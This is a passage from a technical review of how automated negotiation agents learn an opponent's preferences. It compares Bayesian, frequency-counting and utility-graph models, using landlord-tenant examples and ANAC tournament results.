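|---|---|---|
| Concedes very fast at the start | −0.30 | 0.78 |
| Concedes steadily | 0.47 | 0.77 |
| Concedes mostly near the deadline | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| Opens at 0.7 of its maximum utility | 0.28 | 0.63 |

The agents in the top row dropped their target to 0.37 within the first 1% of the negotiation. Against them, the fixed-target model's correlation was negative, so it tended to rank deals in the wrong direction. In the bottom row, a different assumption fails, namely that the other side opens with its best deal.

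The model with the fixed target did poorly even against agents that conceded steadily, so a wrong concession curve can't explain all of its errors. Apart from noise, every simulated agent lowered its target over time, which suited Chang and Fujita's assumption. But an opponent that bluffs or explores may well make an offer that is better for itself than its last one.

Other researchers have added assumptions about behaviour instead of removing them. Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BDI-based Opponent Modeling and Strategy Generation for Multi-Issue Negotiation*, give every profile three scores and multiply them. The scores measure whether the profile makes the other side's offers decline in value, whether it makes the early offers especially good for the other side, and whether the other side's counteroffers improve in a way that fits a measure of similarity. In 2,700 negotiations, the agent's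 typical error in predicting the opponent's utility from the next offer was 0.13, against 0.16 to 0.20 for three other methods. But the scores overlap, because an opponent that starts high and concedes steadily satisfies at least two of them with the same offers. Multiplying them may therefore count the same evidence more than once and make the agent too confident.

Konishi and colleagues still use a fixed target, an assumed concession curve, in the part of their model that learns from offers, though they designed the model so that other researchers can swap in a different curve.

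If an agent already knows what the other side wants, it can learn how the other side concedes instead. Yu, Ren and Zhang (2013) estimated the other side's deadline and reservation value from its concessions in single-issue negotiations. When price is the only issue, a buyer can safely assume that the seller wants more money. With several issues, an agent usually knows neither the preferences nor the concession strategy, and must learn both from a single series of offers.

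### Learning each part separately

Exact updating is not feasible for larger negotiations, so Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable agent keeps a separate probability distribution for each issue weight and each evaluation function. Suppose each issue has eleven possible weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each evaluation function has seven possible shapes. Ten issues then require 10 × (11 + 7) = 180 probabilities, compared with about 10^15 for the exact method.

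To update the weight of the lease, for example, the agent does the following:

1. It replaces every other weight and all the evaluation functions with their current averages.
2. For each possible weight of the lease, it adds up what the offer would then be worth to the tenant.
3. It compares each total with the target, using the same normal curve as before.
4. It applies Bayes' rule to the possible weights of the lease only.

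The agent repeats this for every weight and evaluation function, using the averages from before the offer arrived so that the order of the updates doesn't affect the result. After the tenant's opening offer, it updates only the evaluation functions. It also has to adjust the distributions so that the average weights add up to 1.

According to Hindriks and Tykhonov, the result matches that of the exact method if the averages already predict the other side's preferences reasonably well. Early in a negotiation they usually don't, and the error can be large.

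Suppose the landlord and tenant are also discussing parking and furniture, and the agent knows that the tenant cares only about these two issues, and equally about each. The tenant proposes a garage and a furnished flat. The agent doesn't know whether each is the tenant's favourite option, with a score of 1, or least favourite, with a score of 0. The target at t = 5 is 0.75.

The offer is worth 1 if the tenant wants both, 0.5 if the tenant wants only one of them, and 0 if the tenant wants neither. The first two values are each 0.25 away from the target, while the third is 0.75 away. The exact method therefore gives a probability of about one third to each of three explanations: the tenant wants both, only the garage, or only the furniture.

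The separate method instead gives the furniture its average score of 0.5 when it updates parking. If the tenant wants the garage, the predicted utility is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which matches the target exactly. If not, it is 0.25. The agent therefore becomes practically certain that the tenant wants the garage and, by the same calculation, the furniture. This happens because the method treats its guess about one issue as a fact while it updates the other. The agent's uncertainty falls to nearly zero, when it should be almost 1.6 bits.

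The separate method can also overstate the uncertainty. After the tenant's two-year offer, the exact method gave a probability of 0.70 that rent matters more. The weights are either 2/3 for rent and 1/3 for the lease, or the reverse, and the entropy is 0.88 bits. Suppose the separate method arrives at the same probabilities for each weight, 0.70 that the rent weight is 2/3 and 0.30 that the lease weight is 2/3. It doesn't represent the fact that one weight must be low when the other is high, so multiplying the probabilities gives a 42% chance that the weights are both 2/3 or both 1/3, which is impossible because they must add up to 1. The two entropies add up to 1.77 bits, twice the correct amount.

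The average weights are still right in that case, and so is the expected utility of every deal. The agent can therefore judge which of its possible offers the tenant would like best as well as it could with the joint distribution. It can't tell how sure to be, though, because the separate distributions leave out the links between the parts. Their total entropy may overstate or understate the agent's remaining uncertainty.

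### Results with four and ten issues

Hindriks and Tykhonov tested the exact method in a negotiation over a service, with four issues and 30 options for each, or 810,000 possible deals. The dealer and the buyer had opposite preferences on every issue. The buyer always used the Trade-Off strategy, which searches for deals similar to the other side's offers and treats all issues as equally important. The dealer used one of four strategies, including ABMP, which bases concessions only on the dealer's own preferences.

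| Dealer's strategy | Utility for the dealer | Utility for the buyer |
|---|---|---|
| ABMP | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| Trade-Off | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Bayesian, with or without knowledge of the subject | 0.83 | 0.76 |

The Bayesian dealer scored 0.05 higher than a Trade-Off dealer, while the buyer scored only 0.01 lower. Both dealers scored far higher than ABMP, so most of the improvement over ABMP did not require learning any weights. However, the Trade-Off strategy needs public knowledge of which options resemble each other, which the Bayesian agent did not need.

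The larger negotiation, with ten issues and 7,128,000 possible deals, required the separate method. Trade-Off was again the rival that matched the Bayesian agents' offers, though not their final agreement. Both Trade-Off and the Bayesian agent without knowledge of the subject made large missteps.

These experiments show that a Bayesian model can improve the deals an agent reaches, but not whether its probabilities are accurate, for instance whether profiles given a probability of 0.70 are correct about 70% of the time. Hindriks and Tykhonov left even the comparison between learned and true preferences for future work. Chang and Fujita made that comparison, but only for the average of the hypotheses, which can be accurate even when the spread around it is wrong.

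### Keeping a sample of whole profiles

An agent can work with a random sample of complete profiles, which keeps the links between the parts of each profile without listing every possible one. The agent in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019) generates a fixed number of profiles at the start. Each has a weight and an evaluation function for every issue, and the functions have the same rising, falling and peaked shapes that Hindriks and Tykhonov used. The agent updates the probability of each profile after every offer and estimates the other side's utility by averaging over the profiles.

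Each profile in the sample covers every issue, so a heavy weight on rent always comes with a lighter weight on something else. In the garage and furniture example, the tenant could want at least one of the two in every sampled profile, while the profiles differ on which. Computing time depends on the sample size, which the designer can choose to suit the deadline.

The drawback is that the sample will probably omit the true profile. Seven issues have 5,040 possible orders of importance, and a sample of 1,000 random profiles has an 18% chance of including the right order. A similar profile may be good enough for finding trades, but the sample also limits how much uncertainty the agent can represent. The entropy of 1,000 profiles can't exceed 10 bits, while the entropy of the full set for seven issues, with seven possible shapes for each, starts at 32 bits. After several offers, a few profiles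 may hold nearly all the probability just because the sample contained nothing better.

Particle filters, which engineers use to track moving objects, reduce this problem by periodically dropping the least likely hypotheses, copying the most likely ones and changing the copies slightly. In a negotiation, this would let the agent search more closely around the profiles that fit the offers so far, although the agent could still miss a very different profile that fits just as well.

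A sample can also pair each profile with its own concession rate. The agent could then record that the tenant either cares about rent and concedes slowly or cares about the lease and concedes quickly. The 2019 agent preserves the links between the issues, but it assumes that the other side concedes at a roughly constant rate, so it can still mistake a fast concession for a weak preference.

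## Counting offers, and how accurate the models are

Many negotiating agents estimate the other side's utility function without listing hypotheses about it. They count how often each option appears in the other side's offers and how often the value offered on each issue changes, then compute the estimate directly from these counts. Such frequency models are common among ANAC agents, and the Pocket Negotiator, a program that advises human negotiators, also has one. The models assume that a party offers the options it likes more often than the ones it dislikes, and that it changes its position less often on the issues it cares about. They don't need a concession curve, the assumption that caused the most trouble for the Bayesian agents.

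*Rethinking Frequency Opponent Modeling in Automated Negotiation* (Tunalı, Aydoğan and Sanchez-Anguix, 2017) describes the most popular version, which comes from an ANAC competitor called HardHeaded. The agent scores an option by dividing the number of times that option has appeared by the count for the most frequent option of the same issue. All issues start with the same weight. Whenever an issue keeps the same option from one offer to the next, the agent raises that issue's weight, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1.

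### Five offers from the tenant

Suppose the tenant and the landlord are negotiating over rent, lease length and parking, and the landlord's agent adds 0.1 to the weight of an issue each time it stays the same. The tenant makes five offers:

| Offer | Rent | Lease | Parking | Rent weight | Lease weight | Parking weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 | 1 year | yes | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
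| 2 | $1,800 | 2 years | yes | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| 3 | $1,800 | 1 year | no | 0.42 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 4 | $1,800 | 2 years | yes | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.30 |
| 5 | $1,900 | 1 year | yes | 0.43 | 0.21 | 0.36 |

In the second offer, rent and parking stay the same, so their weights rise from 0.333 to 0.433. The three weights now add up to 1.2, and dividing each by that total gives 0.36, 0.28 and 0.36.

The option scores depend on how often each option appears in its column. A rent of $1,800 appears four times and scores 1, $1,900 appears once and scores 0.25, and $2,000 scores 0. The one-year lease scores 1, the two-year lease 0.67 and the three-year lease 0. Parking scores 1 and no parking 0.25.

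The agent estimates that $1,800 for three years with parking is worth 0.43 + 0 + 0.36 = 0.79 to the tenant, and that $1,900 for one year with parking is worth 0.68. It would therefore ask for a longer lease before it asked for more rent. That is reasonable, but the three-year lease scores 0 because the tenant has never mentioned it, which could mean that the tenant hates the idea or just hasn't offered it yet.

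This takes little computing. For the flat, the agent stores eight counts and three weights. With seven issues and seven options each, it would store 49 counts and 7 weights, while an exact Bayesian agent would have to track billions of profiles. Each new offer requires one addition and one comparison per issue. Each extra issue adds only one weight and one count per option, no matter how many deals or profiles it makes possible.

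The result is a single utility function with no indication of how reliable it is. Counts of one and four give a score of 0.25, and so do counts of 1,000 and 4,000. A designer can't fix this by treating the number of offers as a sample size, because software agents often repeat offers, and the landlord may learn little more from a thousand copies of an offer than from the first.

### When the other side repeats itself

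Repetition also damages the estimate. Suppose the tenant makes the fifth offer ten more times. Each time, all three issues stay the same, so the agent adds 0.1 to every weight and divides by 1.3, which shrinks the differences between the weights by almost a quarter. After ten repetitions the weights are 0.34, 0.32 and 0.34, and the agent has lost nearly everything it had learned about which issues matter most to the tenant. The option scores are even less accurate. A rent of $1,900 has now appeared eleven times and $1,800 only four, so the model rates the higher rent as better for the tenant.

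Tunalı and colleagues saw the same drift towards equal weights in their experiments. They note that many of the best agents repeat offers for long periods to avoid revealing their preferences, and that some agents pick at random among deals of similar value, so a change between two offers may be noise. Later in a negotiation, a party may well concede on an important issue while holding on to several minor ones.

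Their own model compares groups of offers:

1. It divides the offers received so far into windows of equal length that do not overlap.
2. For each issue, it compares the mix of options in the last two windows. It uses a chi-squared test, which checks whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain.
3. Where the mix has changed, it uses the current option scores to check whether the new mix is worth less to the other side. If so, it treats the change as a concession.
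4. If the other side has conceded on at least one issue, it raises the weights of the issues whose mix did not change.

When the tenant repeats one offer, no mix changes and the weights stay the same. Each increase also shrinks as the deadline approaches, because late concessions are a poorer guide to what a party cares about. The increase is 10 × (1 − t⁵), where t is the share of time that has passed, so it is 9.7 halfway through and 4.1 with a tenth of the time left.

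To score the options, the model adds one to every count and takes the fourth root of the ratio. After the ten repetitions, $1,800 would score 0.80 instead of the 0.36 given by the simple count, while $1,900 would score 1 under both methods. The order is still wrong, but the error is much smaller.

The test in step 2 measures doubt in a way, but the agent uses the result only for a yes-or-no decision and then discards it. The test also needs many offers, and a human tenant may make no more than ten. Suppose those ten fall into two windows of five, and the tenant asks for $1,800 in four of the first five and for $1,900 in four of the next five. An ordinary chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.058, just above the model's cutoff of 0.05, so the rent would count as unchanged.

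### Using earlier negotiations

An agent with records of past negotiations can estimate how uncertain it should be. In 2004, Coehoorn and Jennings proposed learning issue weights with kernel density estimation. This method places a small bell curve on each data point and adds the curves together to form a smooth probability distribution.

Suppose the landlord has records of six earlier tenants who gave way on the lease at about the same pace as the present one. Their weights on the lease were 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35 and 0.60. The bell curves add up to a tall hump around 0.30 and a low one at 0.60. A single estimate would be the average, 0.33, which would hide the chance that this tenant, like the sixth, cares a great deal about the lease.

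Baarslag and colleagues class this method as offline, meaning that the agent prepares its model before the talks, from negotiations with similar opponents. The landlord therefore needs records of earlier negotiations and must also know those tenants' true weights, which their offers alone would not reveal. The spread describes only those six people, so it may be quite wrong if the new tenant is a company renting for its staff.

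*ChargingBoul* (2025) describes an agent of the same name that also learns from one negotiation to the next, in this case about how its opponent bids. The agent entered the 2022 ANAC tournament, where each session was a series of 50 timed negotiations. Within each negotiation, it estimates the opponent's preferences with a frequency model. Afterwards, it splits the list of offers it received in half. If the later half has more distinct offers, the agent adds one to an index and repeats the procedure on that half. If the index reaches 5, the agent classifies the opponent as one that saves its new offers for the very end, and plans to concede just as late in the next negotiation. A similar index, based on what the offers were worth to ChargingBoul, separates opponents that hardly concede from those that concede early.

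ChargingBoul uses the frequency model near the deadline. Against an opponent that concedes late, it lowers its minimum from 0.5 to 0.3. It then proposes the best offer it has received if that offer is worth more than 0.3 to itself and, by the model's estimate, less than 0.6 to the opponent. This rule requires an estimate on the right side of 0.6, not just a correct ranking of deals, but counting options does not tie the scores to the opponent's own scale.

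ChargingBoul averaged a utility of 0.724 in the tournament and came second, 0.001 behind the winner. It came first, with 0.742, in an unofficial rerun after a rival team fixed a bug in its own agent. In a later test by the developers of another agent, ANOTO, it came tenth with 0.62. A simple count is evidently good enough for a top agent, but these scores depend just as much on how the agent bids and when it accepts.

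### Ways to score a model

Researchers usually test opponent models on simulated opponents, whose true preferences they know. Suppose the landlord's agent has learned exactly how the tenant scores each rent and each lease length but has the weights backwards, with 0.3 for rent and 0.7 for the lease where the truth is 0.7 and 0.3. The main measures give very different verdicts on this model:

- The correlation between true and estimated utilities, taken over all nine deals, is 0.72.
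- The rank correlation of the issue weights is −1, the worst possible value, because the order is reversed.
- The error in the estimated Pareto frontier is the difference between the areas under the true and the estimated frontier, when one side's utility is plotted against the other's. The true area is 0.70. The agent believes that both sides put 0.7 on the lease, which would make every deal a pure split, with an area of 0.50. The error is 0.20.
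- The performance gain is the utility the agent earns with the model minus what it earns without one, when everything else about the agent stays the same.

The model's correlation of 0.72 is fairly high, even though the model would lead the landlord to overlook the best trade. Most of that correlation comes from the obvious fact that tenants prefer low rents and short leases. A model that gave the issues equal weights, and so contained no information about which matters more, would have a correlation of 0.93.

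Tunalı and colleagues used the first three measures to compare their model with the simple count. They put both models in an agent with the same bidding strategy and ran 3,200 negotiations against five kinds of opponent in eight scenarios.

| Opponent | Utility correlation, simple count | Utility correlation, windows | Weight ranking, simple count | Weight ranking, windows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
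| AgentK | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| IAmHaggler2011 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| TheNegotiatorReloaded | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Boulware | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Conceder | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.38 | 0.67 |

IAmHaggler2011 chooses its offers from a narrow range and often repeats them. Against this opponent, the simple count had its best correlation but its worst ranking of the weights. The windows raised the ranking score to 0.78 and, against the Conceder, halved the frontier error from 0.070 to 0.035. But in a small laptop-buying scenario, the simple count had a slightly better correlation, and against TheNegotiatorReloaded its frontier error was no worse.

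The gap between the columns matters because an agent finds trades by knowing which issues the other side cares about. The simple count was much worse at identifying those issues than its correlations suggest.

### Counting against Bayesian learning

To measure performance gain, Baarslag and colleagues took six learning models from ANAC agents, four based on counting and two on Bayes' rule. They put each model into the same four agents, which differed only in how fast they conceded. Each agent drew up a set of deals that were about equally good for itself, then used the model to pick the one estimated to be best for the opponent.

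| Model | Average utility, clock running | Average utility, clock stopped during each round |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect knowledge | 0.7285 | 0.7235 |
| HardHeaded (counting) | 0.7260 | 0.7196 |
| Smith (counting) | 0.7156 | 0.7199 |
| IAMhaggler (Bayesian) | 0.7178 | 0.7111 |
| Hindriks and Tykhonov's scalable model (Bayesian) | 0.7077 | 0.7124 |
| No model | 0.7125 | 0.7050 |

The two counting models left out of the table did about as well as HardHeaded's. Smith's was the slow model that did well only when the clock was stopped, so the speed of a counting model depends on how it is programmed. The scalable Bayesian model was nearly as slow. It did worse than the agents with no model when the clock was running and better than them when it was stopped. Even then it did worse than all four counting models, so its slowness explains only part of the difference.

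The scalable Bayesian model did worse than no model on average because of one opponent out of eight, an agent that ranks all possible deals from best to worst for itself and offers them in that order. How fast this agent concedes depends on the number and value of the possible deals, so it probably doesn't concede at a fixed rate. Against it, agents did 0.054 worse with the Bayesian model than with no model, and 0.006 better with HardHeaded's count. Against the other seven opponents, the Bayesian model gave an average gain of 0.002.

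The gains from counting are just as concentrated. HardHeaded's count gained 0.052 against an agent called Gahboninho and 0.039 against one called IAMcrazyHaggler, but less than 0.01 against each of the other six. Perfect knowledge also gained less than 0.01 against each of those six, so no model could have gained much against them.

IAMcrazyHaggler makes random offers, and the scalable Bayesian model did slightly worse than no model against it. Counting can still work against random offers. Suppose the tenant picks at random among the deals worth at least 0.65 in the original negotiation over rent and lease length. There are four: $1,800 for one, two or three years, and $1,900 for one year. The lowest rent appears in three of the four and the one-year lease in two. Two offers in a row will have the same rent 62.5% of the time and the same lease 37.5% of the time, so an agent that counts how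 often each issue stays the same will correctly give rent the higher weight, even though the tenant isn't conceding. A Bayesian agent that assumes a falling target would favour whatever profile made each offer worth less to the tenant than the last.

Counting works less well as the tenant's minimum falls. At a minimum of 0.30, seven of the nine deals qualify, and $1,900 appears as often as $1,800. Two offers in a row have the same rent 39% of the time and the same lease 35% of the time, a difference that is hard to detect without many offers. If the tenant is willing to propose any deal, every option is equally common and the new offers contain no information about the tenant's preferences.

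Pocola's (2022) bachelor's thesis at Delft, *Opponent Modeling in Automated Bilateral Negotiation*, found this pattern in simulations that tested the Smith model against opponents that choose at random among deals above a falling target. The model became almost perfectly accurate when the opponent conceded mostly near the deadline, but when the opponent conceded quickly, it did well for about 30 offers and then got worse.

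Pocola also tested two versions of a perceptron, a simple learning program that adjusts its estimate after every offer. One version assumed that every offer was worth the maximum to the opponent, and the other received the true value. Against the fast conceder, the first version's correlation eventually fell to zero, while the second quickly became accurate and did not decline in the same way. The counting model lacked the same information that the Bayesian agents had to guess, which is how much each offer is worth to the party making it. Counting avoids an explicit guess by treating every offer as good for the opponent, which is roughly true when the opponent is stubborn.

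According to Pocola, a 2013 comparison led by Baarslag found that the best Bayesian model was about half as accurate as the best counting model. The comparison also concluded that the best models were close to perfect. That is hard to reconcile with the scores of between 0.32 and 0.58 that the most popular counting model got for ranking weights four years later. The most likely explanation is that the 2013 conclusion was based on measures that penalize errors in the weights only lightly.

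The poor record of Bayesian models may be due to their assumptions rather than to Bayesian learning itself. With the more cautious assumption that Chang and Fujita used, a Bayesian model reached a correlation of 0.77 against steady conceders. That is in the range of the counting models, although the opponents were different, so the figures are not directly comparable. Counting is safer when an agent knows nothing about how its opponent concedes and can expect thousands of varied offers. With only ten offers, there is little to count, and a Bayesian agent with cautious assumptions can learn more from each one.

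### Counting with people

Human negotiators make few offers, so a model of their preferences can't rely on patterns in how those offers change. *The Impact of Implicit Information Exchange in Human-agent Negotiations* (Johnson and Gratch, 2020) instead uses the size of each demand, dividing how much a person claims on each issue by how much they leave to the other side. Someone who claims eight steps of salary and leaves two has a ratio of 4, and someone who splits the vacation days evenly has a ratio of 1. This method gives an estimate from the first offer on, but the agent must know which direction the person prefers on each issue.

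Of the 280 people recruited to negotiate a job offer with a software agent acting as an HR manager, 232 passed the attention checks and were kept. They had up to seven minutes to negotiate four issues with ten levels each. For each extra level of bonus, the participant gained 3 points and the agent lost 1. For each extra level of vacation, the participant gained 1 point and the agent lost 3. Each side therefore gained 2 points when the participant gave up a level of vacation for a level of bonus. For some participants, the agent learned only from what they said they wanted, while for others it also learned from their offers.

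The agent that also learned from offers estimated people's priorities more accurately but did not reach better deals. Johnson and Gratch point out that a person who doesn't understand the agent's priorities may distrust and reject a trade that would help both sides.

Some versions of the agent also made offers that clearly reflected its priorities, conceding most on its least important issues. These offers seem to have confused participants about those priorities, yet participants ended up with better outcomes. One explanation is that such offers already contain the right trade, so people can benefit without understanding why the agent made them.

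### Does stated confidence match the error rate?

A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. None of the comparisons above tests calibration, because correlation, ranking error and frontier error all evaluate a single best estimate, and performance gain evaluates the deal.

The closest work to a calibration test is a 2007 study by Buffett and Spencer, who used Bayesian learning to sort opponents into classes by their preferences. According to Baarslag and colleagues, the study measured how likely the method was to choose the correct class. That gives the error rate, but a calibration test would also compare it with the probabilities the method had assigned.

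The Bayesian agent that assumed a single rate of concession ended up with a 98% probability that rent mattered more to the tenant, while the one that considered two rates ended up with about 45%. If tenants really are as varied as the second agent assumed, about 45% is right. Either agent might guess right about any one tenant, and a measure based only on each agent's best guess would barely separate them.

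The test is easy to run in simulation. A researcher could run a few thousand negotiations with opponents whose preferences are known, group the model's predictions by probability, and check how often the predictions in each group were right. The result would hold only for the mix of opponents in the simulation, so the researcher would have to repeat the test with opponents that concede quickly, bluff or repeat themselves.

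Counting models don't produce probabilities that can be checked. Researchers could estimate probabilities from the same simulations by recording how often the model ranks two issues correctly after five, fifty and five thousand offers. An agent that ranks rent above the lease could then report, for example, that such rankings have been right 60% of the time after this many offers from this kind of opponent.

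## When the value of one issue depends on another

A tenant staying for one year may want the landlord's furniture, while one staying for three would rather bring their own. Counting models and most Bayesian models score each issue separately, so they give furniture the same value to the tenant regardless of the length of the lease.

The assumption is still standard. Konishi et al. (2026) and Keskin et al. (2026) both make it, and Robu and Klein (2025) note in *Using utility graphs to search for Pareto-optimal outcomes* that most tracks of the ANAC competition do too.

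### What an additive model gets wrong

Suppose the tenant and the landlord have agreed on the rent, and only the lease and the furniture are left.

| Deal | True value to the tenant | Best additive estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year, furnished | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 year, unfurnished | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 3 years, furnished | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 3 years, unfurnished | 0.7 | 0.5 |

Furniture adds 0.6 to the value of a short lease and takes 0.2 off the value of a three-year one, but an additive function has to use a single figure for both. The last column shows the additive function with the smallest squared error, which is off by 0.2 on every deal and ranks the two three-year deals in the wrong order. Seeing more offers won't fix this, because an additive model could do no better even if the tenant told the agent all four true values.

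An agent that sees only offers can do worse. Suppose the tenant alternates between one year furnished and three years unfurnished. Each option appears in half the offers, so a counting model gives all four deals the same top score. A Bayesian model with additive hypotheses has a similar problem. Under additive utility, the tenant's two offers must have the same total value as the two mixed deals, so at least one mixed deal must be worth at least as much to the tenant as the average of the two offers. That average is 0.85, but the mixed deals are worth 0.4 and 0.5.

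A landlord who wants a long lease and has nowhere to store a sofa would therefore propose three years furnished and expect the tenant to like it. If the tenant's reservation value is 0.6, the tenant will refuse. The refusal doesn't change a model that counts only the tenant's offers, so the agent may well propose the same deal again.

Serious errors come from interactions that reverse a preference, and weaker interactions cause much smaller ones. If furniture were worth 0.3 on a short lease and 0.1 on a long one, the best additive estimate would be off by only 0.05 on each deal.

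### How many numbers there are to learn

With seven issues and seven options each, an additive model has 49 scores to learn, plus the weights. If any two issues can interact, there are 21 pairs of issues with 49 combinations of options each, which adds 1,029 numbers to learn. If every deal can have a value unrelated to the others, there are 823,543 values to learn.

Each offer contains one combination for each pair of issues, or 21 of the 1,029. Even if the tenant never repeated a combination, it would take 49 offers to show them all, far more than two people usually exchange. It is also hard to tell what a combination is worth from seeing it once.

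Most pairs of issues probably don't interact, though. For example, a tenant's view on paint colour rarely depends on the notice period. An agent that knew which pairs interact would have far fewer numbers to learn.

### Drawing the interactions as a graph

Robu, Somefun and La Poutré (2005) developed a method for a seller and a buyer negotiating the contents and price of a bundle of items in *Modeling Complex Multi-Issue Negotiations Using Utility Graphs*. Each item is a node in a graph, and an edge joins two items if the value of one depends on the other. The buyer's utility is a sum over clusters of items. A cluster with one item adds that item's own value, and a cluster with several adds the value gained or lost by having them together.

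Suppose the landlord can add three extras to the flat, each costing the landlord $10 a month. On their own, a washing machine is worth $30 a month to the tenant, a pass to the laundry room $25 and a tumble dryer $5. The machine and the pass do the same job, so having both takes $20 off the total. The dryer is far more useful with a washing machine, so having both of those adds $20 to the total.

The gain from trade is a bundle's value to the tenant minus its cost to the landlord, and the price determines how they share it. An agent that judged each extra separately would include the machine and the pass and leave out the dryer, for a gain of 30 + 25 − 20 − 20 = $15. Including the machine and the dryer instead would give a gain of 30 + 5 + 20 − 20 = $35.

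The seller doesn't know the buyer's values and has to estimate them from counteroffers. It starts with a graph of every link that buyers in this market might have, and a table for each cluster with an estimated value for every combination of its items. After each counteroffer, the seller does the following:

1. It compares the buyer's offer with its own last offer, cluster by cluster.
2. Where they differ, it raises its estimate for the combination the buyer asked for and lowers its estimates for all the other combinations in that cluster. The change is 10% if the cluster provides an above-average share of the total gain, and 40% otherwise.
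3. It finds the bundle with the highest estimated gain.
4. It proposes that bundle at a price that includes a further concession.

Suppose the landlord has offered the washing machine alone and the tenant asks for the dryer as well. At the 40% rate, the landlord would raise an estimate of $40 for the pair to $56 and lower an estimate of $30 for the machine alone to $18. If a seller wrongly assumes that two items are substitutes and the buyer keeps asking for both, the updates gradually cancel the effect of that assumption.

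The second step is partly learning and partly concession, since the seller moves towards whatever the buyer asks for and holds out longer where more money is at stake. The estimates therefore reflect the seller's bargaining as well as its beliefs about the buyer. They also have no probabilities attached, so the seller can't tell a well-supported link from one it has never tested.

The graph makes the third step manageable, even though 50 items allow about 10^15 bundles. Suppose a single item connects two groups of ten. The seller finds the best choice for each group separately, once assuming that the connecting item is in the bundle and once assuming that it is out. This takes 2 × (2^10 + 2^10) = 4,096 evaluations, instead of the 2,097,152 needed to check every combination of the 21 items.

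Robu and colleagues ran 2,400 simulated negotiations over 50 items, with clusters of up to four. Even with the strongest interactions, the bundles achieved about 97% of the maximum gain, and the two sides agreed on the contents within about 20 steps. The earlier *Negotiating complex contracts* (Klein, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) used simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a draft contract and sometimes accepts a worse version to avoid getting stuck. This method needs no model of anyone's preferences and also comes close to the best joint result, but Robu and colleagues report that it takes around 2,000 steps for 50 issues.

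These tests made it easier for the seller to learn the buyer's preferences. The seller's starting graph included every link the buyer could have, and its initial estimates were right on average. The separate price also removed much of the confusion between preferences and concessions, because a buyer could concede on price and keep asking for the items it wanted. When a tenant concedes by accepting a longer lease, the landlord can't as easily tell whether the tenant is conceding or prefers the longer lease.

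### Learning the links from earlier customers

An expert could supply the starting graph, but *Retrieving the Structure of Utility Graphs Used in Multi-Item Negotiation* (Robu and La Poutré, 2006) shows how to build it from records of past negotiations. The method adapts collaborative filtering, the technique online shops use to recommend products. The seller needs only one list of items from each past negotiation, either the buyer's first request or the final bundle, and doesn't need to know who the buyer was.

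For each pair of items, the seller calculates how strongly requests for one go with requests for the other. Suppose that out of 1,000 past tenants, 400 asked for a washing machine, 300 for a dryer and 250 for both. If the two requests were unrelated, about 120 would have asked for both. The correlation is

(0.25 − 0.4 × 0.3) / √(0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.7) ≈ 0.58

so the seller adds a link between them. A strongly negative correlation suggests that the items are substitutes.

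Some of these links will be false. If the dryer goes with the washing machine, and the washing machine replaces the laundry pass, then few tenants will ask for both a dryer and a pass. The two will be negatively correlated in the records even if neither directly affects the other's value.

The seller therefore has to decide how many links to keep. Robu and La Poutré tested this with 50 items, 75 true links out of 1,225 possible pairs, and 1,000 past records. To achieve more than 90% of the possible gain, the seller could miss no more than about 15% of the true links. But a graph with three times as many links as the real one, two-thirds of them false, reduced the gain by only about 4%. During the talks, which took around 40 steps, the seller can weaken a false link but cannot add a missing one, so it should include any link it reasonably suspects.

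This method assumes that new buyers resemble earlier ones. A letting platform may have thousands of suitable records, while a landlord with one flat has almost none. The records show only which issues are linked, so the seller still has to learn what each combination is worth to the present buyer.

In the newest work on utility graphs, Robu and Klein use a mediator that knows which issues interact for each side. It asks both sides what particular combinations are worth to them instead of inferring this from their offers. With 50 yes-or-no issues and 50 links between them, the mediator needed about 61,000 questions on average if a few issues had most of the links, and about 807,000 if the links were spread at random. If it could ask only which of two deals a party preferred, it needed 4 to 5.5 times as many. That many questions is practical for software that will answer truthfully, but not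 for a person.

All three versions use yes-or-no issues. Robu and Klein consider it fairly straightforward to allow more options per issue, but the tables grow quickly. Two yes-or-no issues have four combinations, while two issues with seven options each have 49.

### Preferences as overlapping regions

Another approach describes preferences as a list of constraints, each worth a number of points. A tenant might give 10 points to any deal with a lease of one or two years and a rent below $1,900, and 5 points to any deal with parking. A deal's value is the total points for the constraints it meets. Hadfi and Ito (2015), in *Low-Complexity Exploration in Utility Hypergraphs*, point out that this value is nonlinear in the issues but linear in the constraints. If an agent knew the constraints, learning their points would resemble learning additive scores.

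An agent usually doesn't know the other side's constraints. With seven issues and seven ordered options each, there are more than 15,000 ways to pick two issues and a range of options on each, and a constraint can involve more than two issues. Hadfi and Ito (2014), in *Addressing Complexity in Multi-Issue Negotiation via Utility Hypergraphs*, represent constraints as a hypergraph, in which one edge can join any number of issues. They use it to search an agent's utility function more efficiently, not to learn another agent's. Hadfi's doctoral thesis, *Utility Hyper-graphs for Complex Decision Making* (2015), took a step towards opponent modelling with a single formula that covers the common shapes of constraint.

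ANAC's 2014 tournament used constraints of this kind, as Aydoğan, Jonker and colleagues describe in *A Baseline for Non-Linear Bilateral Negotiations*. The negotiations had 10, 30 or 50 issues with ten options each, so the largest had 10^50 possible deals. Agents couldn't see even their own side's constraints and had to query the system for the value of one deal at a time. At a million deals a second, an agent could check less than 2% of the smallest outcome space before the three-minute deadline.

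The winner, AgentM, counted how often its opponent chose each option, issue by issue, and averaged a utility of 0.755. Two other finalists, kGAgent and AgentYK, looked at which options appeared together. They came seventh and eighth of ten, with 0.677 and 0.666. An agent can therefore win with a model that ignores interactions, even where interactions are everywhere, perhaps because finding deals that were good for its own side was already so hard. These results don't show that counting combinations is a bad idea, because the agents also differed in how they searched and conceded.

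### Doing without a model of preferences

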